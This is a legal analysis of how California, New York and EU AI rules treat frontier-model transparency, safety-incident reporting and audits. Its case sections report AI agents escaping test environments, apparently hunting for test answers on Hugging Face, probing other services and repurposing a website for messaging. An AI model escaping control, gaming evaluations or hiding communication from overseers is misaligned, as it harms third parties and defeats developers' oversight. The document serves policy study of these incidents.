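The public received the mathematics model's proofs but not the model itself. Publishing proofs does not deploy the model that wrote them, so neither state's law required a transparency report. Writing the proofs was internal use of the model, and California would require OpenAI to submit a summary of any assessment it had made of catastrophic risk from that use. If OpenAI had made no such assessment and its framework did not call for one, the company could lawfully have filed nothing.

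OpenAI might also claim the EU's exemption for scientific research. That exemption covers only models that a company developed and put into service for research alone, so it would not cover a general model that also wrote code for OpenAI's products.

### Filings so far

Developers can file their California summaries through a secure portal run by Cal OES. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center links to the portal from its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, which repeats the three-month rule but does not include any company's schedule or the number of filings. The California Department of Technology directs developers to the same centre.

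SB 53 does not require developers to publish their schedules for filing risk summaries. OpenAI gives no schedule in its Frontier Governance Framework, and Anthropic did not mention one when it announced its Frontier Compliance Framework. Both companies may have filed every quarter since the law took effect or chosen longer intervals. The annual report that Cal OES must produce from 2027 covers safety incidents, so it does not have to include the number of summaries received.

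Anthropic has, however, published its own risk assessments. Delaney and colleagues cite its *Risk Report: February 2026*, which treats sabotage by AI systems inside the company as a potential threat, and a separate sabotage report on its Claude Opus 4.6 model. To the extent that these reports assess catastrophic risk from internal use, Anthropic could not claim that it had nothing to summarise, though they do not prove that it sent a summary to Cal OES.

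## Reporting safety incidents

A developer may have only days to report a safety incident. It must decide whether the event is reportable, work out when the reporting period began and file a first report. The EU code also requires updates until the developer has resolved the incident. The three regimes differ most in which events developers must report.

### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

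Section 22757.11(d) in California and section 1420(4) in New York define a critical safety incident in the same words. It is any of four events:

- someone accesses, modifies or steals the weights of a frontier model without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
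- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

This list is much narrower than the ordinary meaning of "incident". If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft to either state until someone was injured, possibly months after the thieves began using the model.

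Harm from a catastrophic risk qualifies only if it reaches the thresholds in the definition of "catastrophic risk". If a model escaped its developer's control and cost a bank $900 million, the loss would seem to fall short of the $1 billion threshold for property damage. But a single broken arm is enough if it results from stolen weights or loss of control.

Deception is the only type of incident that developers must report before anyone suffers harm. For example, a developer would have to report a model that told it a safety check had been run when the model had actually disabled the check, if the episode also showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during evaluations designed to provoke it is excluded. This is sensible, because having to report every time a test provoked deception would discourage developers from testing.

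A narrow definition spares a small office such as New York's DIGIT from sorting through thousands of trivial reports. But it fits poorly with the laws' stated purpose. According to SB 53's findings, reproduced by AGORA, the Legislature wanted incident reports to help the government respond when dangerous capabilities "emerge". Yet every event on the list except deception becomes reportable only after someone has suffered harm.

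SB 53 encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving foundation models below the computing threshold. The New York State Senate text does not include this encouragement. In both states, members of the public can also report incidents. Officials must review reports from developers and may review those from the public.

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

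- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

One death is enough to make an event a serious incident, even if the developer has not lost control of anything. The Act's definition requires harm to have occurred, although OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* describes it as including events that "may cause" such harm. The code uses a separate term, "near miss", for a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not.

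The Commission has published draft guidance on Article 73, which covers high-risk AI systems such as recruitment software. It explains how serious a harm must be, and how closely linked to the AI, to count as a serious incident. An indirect link is sufficient, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, for example when a system misreads a medical scan and a doctor's later decision harms the patient. Breaches of fundamental rights count only if they interfere with those rights significantly and on a large scale, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. The draft, the European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), expressly leaves out the duty for general-purpose models, so developers of those models can use it only as a hint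 about their own duty.

The code and the Act also differ on cybersecurity. The code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach", including theft of model weights, but Article 3(49) of the Act does not mention such breaches. Under the code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail in any conflict, so a company whose weights had been stolen might argue that it had no serious incident to report. The AI Office could answer that weights are valuable property and that, under its own terms, the code should be interpreted in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk. The second reading seems better, because otherwise the five-day deadline would often have nothing to apply to.

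Some invented cases show how far apart the definitions are:

| Event | California and New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Spies copy a model's weights, and nobody suffers an injury | Not reportable | Five days, if the theft is a serious incident |
| A model in ordinary use hides from its developer that it has switched off its own monitoring | Reportable, if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably a near miss |
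| Criminals direct a model step by step to steal $20 million | Not reportable | 15 days for serious harm to property, or five if they used a serious cybersecurity breach |
| A chatbot's advice contributes to one user's death | Not reportable, unless the developer had lost control of the model | Ten days |
| A model escapes its developer's control and permanently disables a power station, and a worker dies | Reportable | Two days |

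The states go further than the EU only on deception, because a model that deceives its developer may not have harmed anyone yet.

### When the deadline begins

| Regime | Event | Time allowed | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Any critical safety incident | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York | Any critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to believe so reasonably |
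| California and New York | Critical safety incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers that risk |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The company becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The same |
| EU code | Death | 10 days | The same |
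| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | The same |

Section 22757.13 contains California's deadlines, section 1422 New York's, and Measure 9.3 the EU code's.

In New York, a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred is enough to require a report, so a developer cannot postpone reporting by prolonging its investigation. California's text refers only to "discovering" the incident, so a developer could argue that it discovered nothing until its engineers had confirmed the cause. Under the EU code, a developer must also report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. It can exceed the deadlines in "exceptional circumstances", which the code does not define.

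Under the 24-hour rule, a developer must warn a suitable authority, such as the police, only if an event already qualifies as a critical safety incident. If thieves had stolen a model's weights and were preparing an attack with them, the rule would not apply because nobody would have been injured yet. A sensible developer would call the police anyway, but neither law would require it to.

The EU code allows ten days to report a death but only five to report a cyberattack, presumably because an attack can spread and officials who learn of it early can warn other targets. The code does not specify which deadline applies if an incident falls into several categories, but a cautious company would use the shortest.

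Under Measure 9.1, signatories look for incidents by reviewing police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They also tell users and other companies how to report problems to them. The state laws contain no duty to search for incidents. They require a large developer's safety framework to describe how it identifies critical safety incidents, but a developer that looks less carefully will discover fewer of them.

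### What the report must contain

In a state report, the developer gives the date of the event, explains why it qualifies as a critical safety incident, describes it in a "short and plain statement", and indicates whether it was associated with internal use. Neither statute requires the developer to name the model, explain the cause or describe what it has done to prevent a recurrence. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but does not have to.

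Measure 9.2 of the EU code requires much more. To the best of its knowledge, the company must report:

1. when the incident began and ended;
2. the harm and who suffered it;
3. the chain of events that led to it;
4. the model involved;
5. the material that shows the model's involvement;
6. the company's response, taken or planned;
7. any action it recommends to the authorities;
8. the root cause;
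9. any related patterns from its monitoring of the model, including data on near misses.

The first report only has to include items 1 to 7. The root-cause analysis can come later, and must cover the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. If a customer's AI assistant deleted a hospital's records, an account of the events would state that the assistant ran a deletion command at 3 a.m. In the root-cause analysis, the developer would have to explain why. For example, the assistant might have read a malicious instruction in an email, and the filter meant to catch such instructions might have failed.

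A company often cannot reconstruct an incident unless it was already keeping records. The EU code's recitals warn that relevant information may be scattered or overwritten by the time the company learns of the incident. Signatories must therefore track this information in advance and keep the documentation for at least five years.

Until the incident is resolved, the company must file an updated report at least every four weeks. It must file a final report with all nine items within 60 days of resolving the incident. An incident counts as resolved once the company has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks, so the company has considerable influence over when the 60 days begin.

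The European Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The template's fields follow the code's list. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the template apparently has no field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which is awkward because developers report in stages.

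Companies may hesitate to report a failure to a regulator that can fine them. Under the code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal says it remains to be seen whether this principle will hold in practice. A report could still lead officials to ask whether the company's safeguards were adequate.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced unreleased model, could carry out cyberattacks. EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reports that, to find the limits of the models' abilities, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block high-risk actions. OpenAI ran the test in an environment it described as highly isolated.

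The agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, apparently looking for the answers to their test. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July. The agents accessed five datasets that seemed related to such tests. Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' models or data.

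Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. It had also alerted the authorities, according to IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*. OpenAI attributed the attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

OpenAI had clearly lost control of its agents, but no physical injuries are known, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. Assuming that at least one of the models was trained with more than 10^26 operations, the state laws could require OpenAI to report the incident only on the grounds of deception.

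The exclusion for evaluations would probably not help OpenAI. It covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and this test measured skill at exploiting software flaws. The test was not designed to provoke deception even if, as OpenAI could argue, testing hacking ability naturally provokes attempts to get around controls.

OpenAI has a stronger argument about the word "deceptive". Its agents escaped through a flaw in the software around them, which is closer to breaking in than to deceiving anyone. An attorney general could respond that the agents aimed to pass off stolen answers as their own work, and that the evaluation was one of OpenAI's ways of monitoring them. Neither state's law defines deception. The EU code's definition covers only behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including when a model does this to evade oversight.

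The breach would also have to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. The attorney general has a better case on this point, since a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is one of the listed ways a model can cause a catastrophe, and OpenAI itself called the breach a "warning shot". But the agents attacked one company and took little, so it is hard to infer that they could have done $1 billion in damage. On balance, the breach probably was not a critical safety incident.

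*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that the episode shows a need for better information-sharing requirements. The legislators who wrote SB 53 and the RAISE Act also wanted more than the laws provide. They and an Illinois legislator called on AI companies to negotiate a safety pact that third parties would verify, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

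In the EU, the breach fits the code's five-day category of serious cybersecurity breaches far more easily. It is less clearly a serious incident under the Act, because that depends on whether the intrusion seriously harmed property or infringed fundamental-rights obligations. The agents were also being tested, which complicates the question. MLex (2026) notes that the Act's exemption for testing before release does not extend to real-world testing. It is unclear whether the exemption covers a laboratory test that accidentally becomes a real attack.

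Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that experts think the Act does not apply to such incidents, but that a Commission official thinks it can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. The official's interpretation makes sense, because the exemption protects experiments that remain experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement also helps the Commission's case if that model was already on the EU market, because the exemption would be harder to claim for it than for the unreleased model.

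If the breach qualified under each regime and OpenAI first had enough information on 20 July, the dates would have been:

| Regime | End of the period | Does the breach qualify? | Known filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 23 July | Probably not; the law was not yet in force | None due |
| EU code | 25 July | Probably, though the testing exemption is disputed | OpenAI notified the Commission by 23 July |
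| California | 4 August | Probably not | None known |

EFE reported that a Commission spokesman confirmed the notification on 23 July. OpenAI may have sent it earlier. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that, according to Commission officials, both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of their incidents before these became public, which for OpenAI would mean by 21 July. The notification would then have been on time even if OpenAI had begun to suspect its own agents on 16 July, when Hugging Face went public.

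It is not known whether the notification contained all seven items the code requires in an initial report. If OpenAI filed a complete report on 25 July and the incident remained unresolved, updates were due by 22 August and 19 September. If OpenAI resolved the incident on 1 October, the final report was due by 30 November.

According to Hardwareluxx, which cites Euronews, the Commission later decided that the companies had not volunteered enough information. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their security, external evaluations and monitoring. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as an investigation by the AI Office. By October, the Commission had not announced a finding that either company had broken the Act.

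California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so a report could exist without anyone outside government knowing. The Attorney General sued OpenAI over the breach on 16 November for public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Press accounts of the suit do not mention a failure to report under SB 53. That would be consistent with the breach falling outside the law's definition of an incident, though prosecutors may have had other reasons for their choice of claims.

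### Other incidents in 2026

Besides Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software library, in May, according to independent security researchers who made the episode public in September. They said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the library for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim. A Commission spokesman said OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

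Whether OpenAI should have filed an incident report depends on whose account is right. Ordinary use of a public library is not an incident. A failed attempt to exploit a flaw would be a near miss, which does not by itself require a report. Only a successful attack with serious consequences would clearly start a reporting deadline.

News reports conflict on whether OpenAI told the AI Office about another case, in which its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised forum for exchanging messages. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported it, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* quoted the Commission as confirming a report. OpenAI may have filed late, or the two outlets may have meant different communications. The Next Web adds that nothing was stolen and nobody has shown measurable harm, so no deadline obviously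 applied. If so, the report was useful to the AI Office but perhaps not compulsory.

California's complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but told investigators of more than 80. IBTimes UK notes that this does not mean 80 successful attacks, and the court has not tested the allegations. Even if the figures are correct, they do not show a breach of SB 53's reporting rule, because the rule requires confidential reports to Cal OES and usually does not cover an escape that injures nobody. OpenAI told CBS News that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem and that OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to address it.

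The complaint also mentions Australian government websites. If OpenAI's agents gained access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, OpenAI would have to report it in California or New York only if it led to physical injury, or if the agents had also deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. In the EU, access to medical records might count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days. The fundamental-rights category would be harder to apply, because EU privacy law would not normally protect Australians' records held in Australia. If the model was unreleased, the Commission would also have trouble showing an effect on the EU market.

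Anthropic's models reached the internet in a different way from OpenAI's. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity tests because a configuration error had left supposedly isolated environments connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Anthropic found the three cases by reviewing more than 140,000 test runs after the Hugging Face breach, Hardwareluxx reports.

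It is harder to argue that the models deceived their developer here than in OpenAI's case, because the configuration error gave them a connection and they did not have to break out. The breaches would therefore very probably not be critical safety incidents unless they caused death, injury or enormous damage. They could be serious cybersecurity breaches under the EU code, though the same dispute about testing applies.

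Anthropic's deadlines would run from when it discovered the breaches, not from when they happened. If its reviewers found one on 27 July, a five-day deadline would have ended on 1 August and California's 15-day deadline on 11 August. The public disclosure does not show whether Anthropic met its deadlines, because they depend on when its staff first recognised what had happened. Commission officials confirmed that Anthropic informed them before going public, but no filing with Cal OES is known.

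### Using a federal rule instead

Both states let developers report incidents under a federal system instead of the state's. Cal OES in California or DIGIT in New York would first have to adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. That document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter.

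A developer chooses this option by declaring its intention to the state office. It then meets the state's reporting duty by following the federal rule, and violates state law if it breaks that rule. This could give legal force to an otherwise voluntary federal guidance document.

New York requires developers to send DIGIT a copy of every critical safety incident report at the same time as they report to the federal authorities. California has no such requirement, so Cal OES might not learn of incidents that developers report only to the federal authorities.

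A federal rule might also satisfy one state but not the other. A ten-day deadline would be stricter than California's 15 days, but New York could hardly accept it as substantially equivalent to 72 hours. A developer would then report to the federal government to satisfy California and separately to DIGIT.

### Yearly reports on incidents

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. DIGIT's yearly reports begin on 1 January 2028 and can also contain other information relevant to the safety of frontier models. Both offices must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

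Keeping developers anonymous will be difficult because there are so few of them. If California's first report described a single cyberattack by AI agents being tested in July 2026, readers would know which company was responsible. Cal OES might therefore publish little more than the number of incidents.

A count of zero could mean that developers had no reportable incidents, that they failed to report some, or that events such as the Hugging Face breach did not meet the definition. Cal OES could make the count more informative by separating developers' reports from the public's and by recording how many reports it judged not to qualify, although SB 53 requires neither.

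## Outside assessment: what was drafted and what survived

Developers themselves write the frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports that the three regimes require. Outsiders can check this work in three ways, which are easy to confuse because people call all of them audits:

- An external evaluator tests the model, for example by trying to get it to explain how to make a nerve agent.
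- An auditor examines the company's records to find out whether it followed its own safety framework.
- A regulator uses legal powers to demand documents or access to the model, even if the company objects.

Each kind of check can miss what another would find. Suppose a company's framework promises a cyberattack test before every release. An auditor could confirm that the company ran the test on time without noticing that the test was far too easy. An external evaluator with a harder test might find that the model was dangerous, but would not learn that the company had skipped a promised test on biological weapons. Only a regulator could compel the company to hand over evidence it wanted to withhold.

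| Check | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluators test the model | Large developers describe their approach and report the extent of outside involvement | The same, but they must describe the approach in detail | Signatories must arrange it, with two exceptions |
| An auditor checks compliance with the framework | Not required | Not required | Not required; signatories assess their own adherence |
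| The regulator tests the model | No such power in SB 53 | No such power in the RAISE Act | Article 92 of the AI Act |

### California's audit clauses

Section 22603(e) of SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2026 to assess their compliance with the bill. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the state would have set the auditing standards. The public and the Attorney General would have received redacted records, and the Attorney General could have asked for the full versions. Because SB 1047 set its own safety duties, the auditor would have measured companies against the state's rules.

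SB 53 had no audit clause until 16 July 2025, when the Assembly committee added one despite objections from the technology industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). Under the clause, an auditor would have checked whether companies followed their own safety protocols. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said the bill was based on companies defining those protocols, publishing them and then having to follow them.

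The Assembly committee's July text sets out the clause as section 22757.16. From 1 January 2030, a large developer would have hired an independent auditor at least once a year to report on two matters:

- whether the company had substantially complied with its safety protocol, and any substantial failures during the past year;
- any parts of the protocol too unclear for the auditor to tell whether the company had complied.

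The word "substantially" would have kept trivial lapses out of the report, such as the test that Anthropic finished three days late. The second item could have had more effect, because it dealt with vague promises. An auditor could have listed OpenAI's statement that it "may from time to time" run lighter tests as uncheckable, which would have put some pressure on OpenAI to rewrite it. SB 53 as enacted doesn't assign anyone outside the company to look for such statements.

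Auditors would have had access to everything the company produced under the law, and to any other material they reasonably needed. Each audit team would have had to include an expert in corporate compliance and a technical expert in foundation model safety. Within 30 days of finishing, the auditor would have sent the Attorney General a high-level summary. The public would have learned little from it, because the text exempted the summaries from the public records law and let the Attorney General publish only anonymised and aggregated information.

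By 5 September, legislators had removed the clause. The Assembly committee listed it first among changes made "to address opposition concerns". Other provisions on outside assessment became weaker or disappeared in the same period:

| Subject | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Safety framework | How, and how far, the company uses third parties; how far outsiders could reproduce its assessments | How the company approaches using third parties |
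| Report at release | Results of assessments by contractors; how long and how fully they had access; whether they were independent; any limits on what they could test or disclose | A summary of the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors who assess catastrophic risk | Employees only |

The details about access would have helped readers of transparency reports most. When a company writes that an outside organisation "tested the model before release", that could mean six weeks with a version that had no safeguards, or three days with the version every customer gets. The organisation may also have signed an agreement that lets the company veto publication. The July text would have required the company to disclose all this, but now the company can leave it out and very likely still comply with section 22757.12(c).

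The committee noted that SB 53's whistleblower provisions no longer protect third parties such as red-teamers and auditors. An evaluator who discovered that a developer had misreported its test results could tell the Attorney General, but could not rely on SB 53 for protection if the developer then ended the contract.

### New York's audit clause

Accounts of the RAISE Act disagree about audits because they describe different versions of the bill. New York's legislature reprints a bill after each amendment and adds a letter to its number, so Assembly bill A6453 became A6453-A and then A6453-B.

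An early version of New York's RAISE Act required audits, and in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a coalition of opponents objected to "the annual independent audits mandated in Article 44-B, § 1421(4)". Lawmakers passed a later version, the B print, in June 2025. Its text, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), uses section 1421(4) for incident reports and does not require an audit in any other section. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* confirms that lawmakers removed the outside review of safety plans before passage, along with a ban on firing employees who flag risks.

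It is less certain which reprint dropped the clause. California's Assembly committee wrote in July 2025 that the RAISE Act required independent audits, and called this arguably the most significant difference from SB 53. Its footnote links to the A print, which suggests that the A print still contained the audit requirement and the B print removed it. If so, the committee was comparing SB 53 with a version New York's lawmakers had already abandoned. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* made the same mistake when it listed third-party audits among the duties in the bill awaiting Governor Hochul's decision.

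The B print required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Developers did not have to show anyone the records, but investigators could have used them after an accident. The March 2026 amendment removed this record-keeping duty.

The remaining duty, in section 1421(1)(e), is to describe in detail how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists this description among the contents of a developer's plan. A company that relies on external evaluators should therefore explain what they test and at what stage. Like California, New York sets no minimum number of evaluators, hours of testing or level of access. A company could probably write that it carries out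 all its assessments itself, then report at release that no third party took part.

### External evaluators under the EU code

The EU code asks for much more, although its drafters also narrowed this duty. Commitment II.11 of the third draft, from March 2025, would have required signatories to obtain independent external assessments of systemic risk, including model evaluations, before release, unless the model could be deemed sufficiently safe. Appendix 3.5 of the final code requires external model evaluations only.

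A risk assessment covers more than testing the model. Under the draft, an outside assessor might have questioned how the company estimated the likelihood of a cyberattack, or whether its limit for acceptable risk made sense. Under the final code, an external evaluator measures what the model can do and how it behaves, while the company draws the conclusions and reports them to the AI Office in the Model Report.

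Evaluators must have expertise in the risk concerned, experience in testing models and adequate information security. If they need access to confidential business information, they must agree to protect it. They must also be independent, which the code's glossary defines as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory or its subsidiaries and associates. The signatory must not control their conclusions or recommendations.

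This definition clearly rules out a subsidiary, but many cases are less clear. An evaluator that earns 70 percent of its income from one developer would have a strong reason to avoid disappointing it, even if nobody pressured its staff, while one that earns 2 percent could lose the contract without much harm. The code sets no percentage at which payment becomes dependence. A small non-profit that relies on a developer's free computing credits raises the same problem, even though it receives no money. Since the company must explain its choice of evaluator in the Model Report, the AI Office can at least ask about such ties.

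Under Appendix 3.4, evaluators should receive, as appropriate, the model's written reasoning, raw outputs from inside the model, and a version with as few safeguards as possible. They need that version because a test of the finished product may only measure how good its filter is. If the filter blocks 98 percent of questions about pathogens, testing only the filtered model reveals little about the answers someone could get by bypassing the filter. Evaluators also need information about the model, enough computing power and help from the company's engineers. The signatory may not store or analyse evaluators' test runs without their permission, since a developer that knew the questions could train the model to pass.

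The indicative 20 business days for testing apply to external evaluators as well as the company's own staff. A company that gave an outside team access on Monday and launched that Friday would have to explain why four days were enough.

Under one of two exceptions, a signatory can do without external evaluators if its model is about as safe as a suitable older model, or safer, for the risk in question. Since the older model can predate the code, a company could release a new model even if no independent evaluator had examined either one.

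The second exception covers a company that looked for qualified evaluators early, notified those it had identified, and still could not appoint any. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of an early search. If a company planned to start testing on 25 January 2027 and launch on 1 March, a call of that length would have to open by 28 December 2026, counting public holidays as business days. This would leave no time to choose an evaluator or sign a contract. If those steps took four weeks, the call would have to open by 30 November.

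A reluctant company could set up its search for external evaluators to fail by offering a low fee, demanding a veto over publication or setting security conditions that only a large contractor could meet. It would then have to justify the lack of evaluators in its Model Report and account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks were acceptable. The AI Office could compare the terms with those other signatories offered, though probably only after the launch.

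Measure 3.5 also requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators for testing the model or publishing their findings, provided the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not deliberately accessing confidential user data. This protection is stronger than anything SB 53 offers outside testers, but evaluators would presumably have to rely on the AI Office to enforce it.

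Under the code, a company assesses its own adherence to its framework, and no provision requires an outside audit of that adherence. Measure 8.1, which covers how a company allocates responsibility internally, calls for external assurance only where appropriate.

### Inspection by the European Commission

The Commission's powers come from the AI Act, so they also cover companies such as Meta that have not signed the code. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for the documentation the Act requires and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request and set a deadline. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company to settle what officials need. The questions the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic after the Hugging Face breach are the kind of request Article 91 allows.

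Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board. The Office can do this if the information it obtained under Article 91 is not enough to assess compliance, or if it needs to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. In the second case, officials do not have to suspect that the company has broken any rule.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to test a model on its behalf, and can demand access through the company's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code. The company neither chooses nor pays these experts, which removes a conflict of interest present in both audits and external evaluations. But the Commission will test models only occasionally, whereas Appendix 3.5 applies to every model outside its exceptions. Article 92 also sets no deadline for completing an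 evaluation, so customers might use a dangerous model for months while officials test it.

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act entitles state officials to run tests, so an attorney general who doubted a company's test results would have to obtain evidence through an investigation or a lawsuit.

### The dispute over mandatory audits

Supporters of audits pointed to the weakness of self-reporting. The Assembly committee argued that the public should not expect complete honesty from AI developers reporting on themselves, just as a teacher would not expect it from students grading their own exams. Newsom's working group argued that even an honest company can disclose only what it knows, and that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of a new technology that people are adopting so quickly.

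The working group cited the historical example of the energy industry, whose own simulations had shown potentially irreversible harm. The group argued that stronger outside assessment could have given policymakers independent evidence in time to limit the damage. It also saw benefits for developers, since companies that could prove good practice might face less liability, and public, verified results would make careless competitors easier to identify.

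These arguments support outside assessment in general, but they support the audit in SB 53 less strongly than the committee implied. The working group named scale, diversity and independence as the strengths of third-party evaluation. It wrote that thousands of people are willing to look for risks, and that they come from more varied backgrounds than a developer's staff. Scale and diversity are reasons to give many researchers access to models, as Measure 3.5 of the EU code does, but a single auditor reading confidential records provides neither.

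Independence is a problem too. The working group wanted assessors without "commercial and contractual entanglement with AI developers", and distinguished them from contractors whom developers hire. SB 53's auditor would have been called independent, but the developer would have chosen and paid the firm each year. An auditor that reported many failures might not get the next contract. This conflict weakens the case for audits but doesn't defeat it, because financial auditors face the same pressure and people still generally trust audited accounts more than unaudited ones.

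Opponents objected mainly to cost and delay. R Street Institute's coalition warned that New York's requirements would slow the cycle of testing and improvement, and that developers might spend so much on checklists that consumers would end up less protected. It also argued that audits and other reviews before release would keep new companies out of the market. MultiState reports concerns about the audit's cost and effectiveness.

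The cost argument is weak for the companies these laws now cover. For a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, a $2 million audit would cost 0.4 percent of yearly revenue. Even the RAISE bill of June 2025 covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation to train frontier models. The concern about delay applies to reviews required before a release, but SB 53's auditor would have reviewed the past year and could not have delayed a launch.

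A stronger objection concerned who would do the audits. Commenters on the working group's March 2025 draft said that the field was immature and lacked evaluation standards, and that evaluators had trouble getting access to models. If only two or three firms understand both corporate compliance and AI model safety, they can charge what they like, and a developer that dismisses one has few replacements. A poor audit might even do harm by giving the public false confidence.

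The committee's answer was to start audits in 2030. It argued that governments can create markets that serve the public when economic forces do not, and that a fixed date would give auditors time to build their businesses. This seems right, because few firms will train auditors for a service that nobody has to buy. The shortage of auditors was therefore a good reason to start late, and perhaps to keep the first audit simple. It was a weaker reason to remove the clause, since the shortage may last as long as audits remain voluntary.

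Trade secrets came up mostly in the debate about disclosure. In September 2025, after the audit clause had been removed, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet told the Assembly committee that SB 53 still put sensitive information at risk. Audits create a similar risk because another organisation holds the company's most valuable documents. The July clause contained no confidentiality rule for auditors, but legislators could have added one. An auditor bound to secrecy can also examine material that a company would never publish, so audits may suit sensitive information better than public reports do.

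Anthropic supported the September version of SB 53, which had no audit requirement. It told the committee that the working group had endorsed "trust but verify" and that the bill implemented this through disclosure requirements. Disclosure helps outsiders spot contradictions, and a false statement can bring a penalty. But the enacted law still provides much more trust than verification, because readers of a system card have to rely on the company's account of its own tests.

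### New audit rules and proposals in 2026

Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring yearly independent audits from 2028, two years before California's abandoned audit clause would have taken effect. If a developer uses the same framework in all three states, the Illinois audit would probably also cover promises it made in California and New York.

New York lawmakers have tried to restore what they removed. On 15 May 2026, Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill that would require every large frontier developer to hire a "third party verifier" each year. The text of the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) gives the verifier four questions:

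- Has the company complied with its framework, and where has it failed?
- Which parts of the framework need more clarity or detail?
- Do the company's redactions follow the law?
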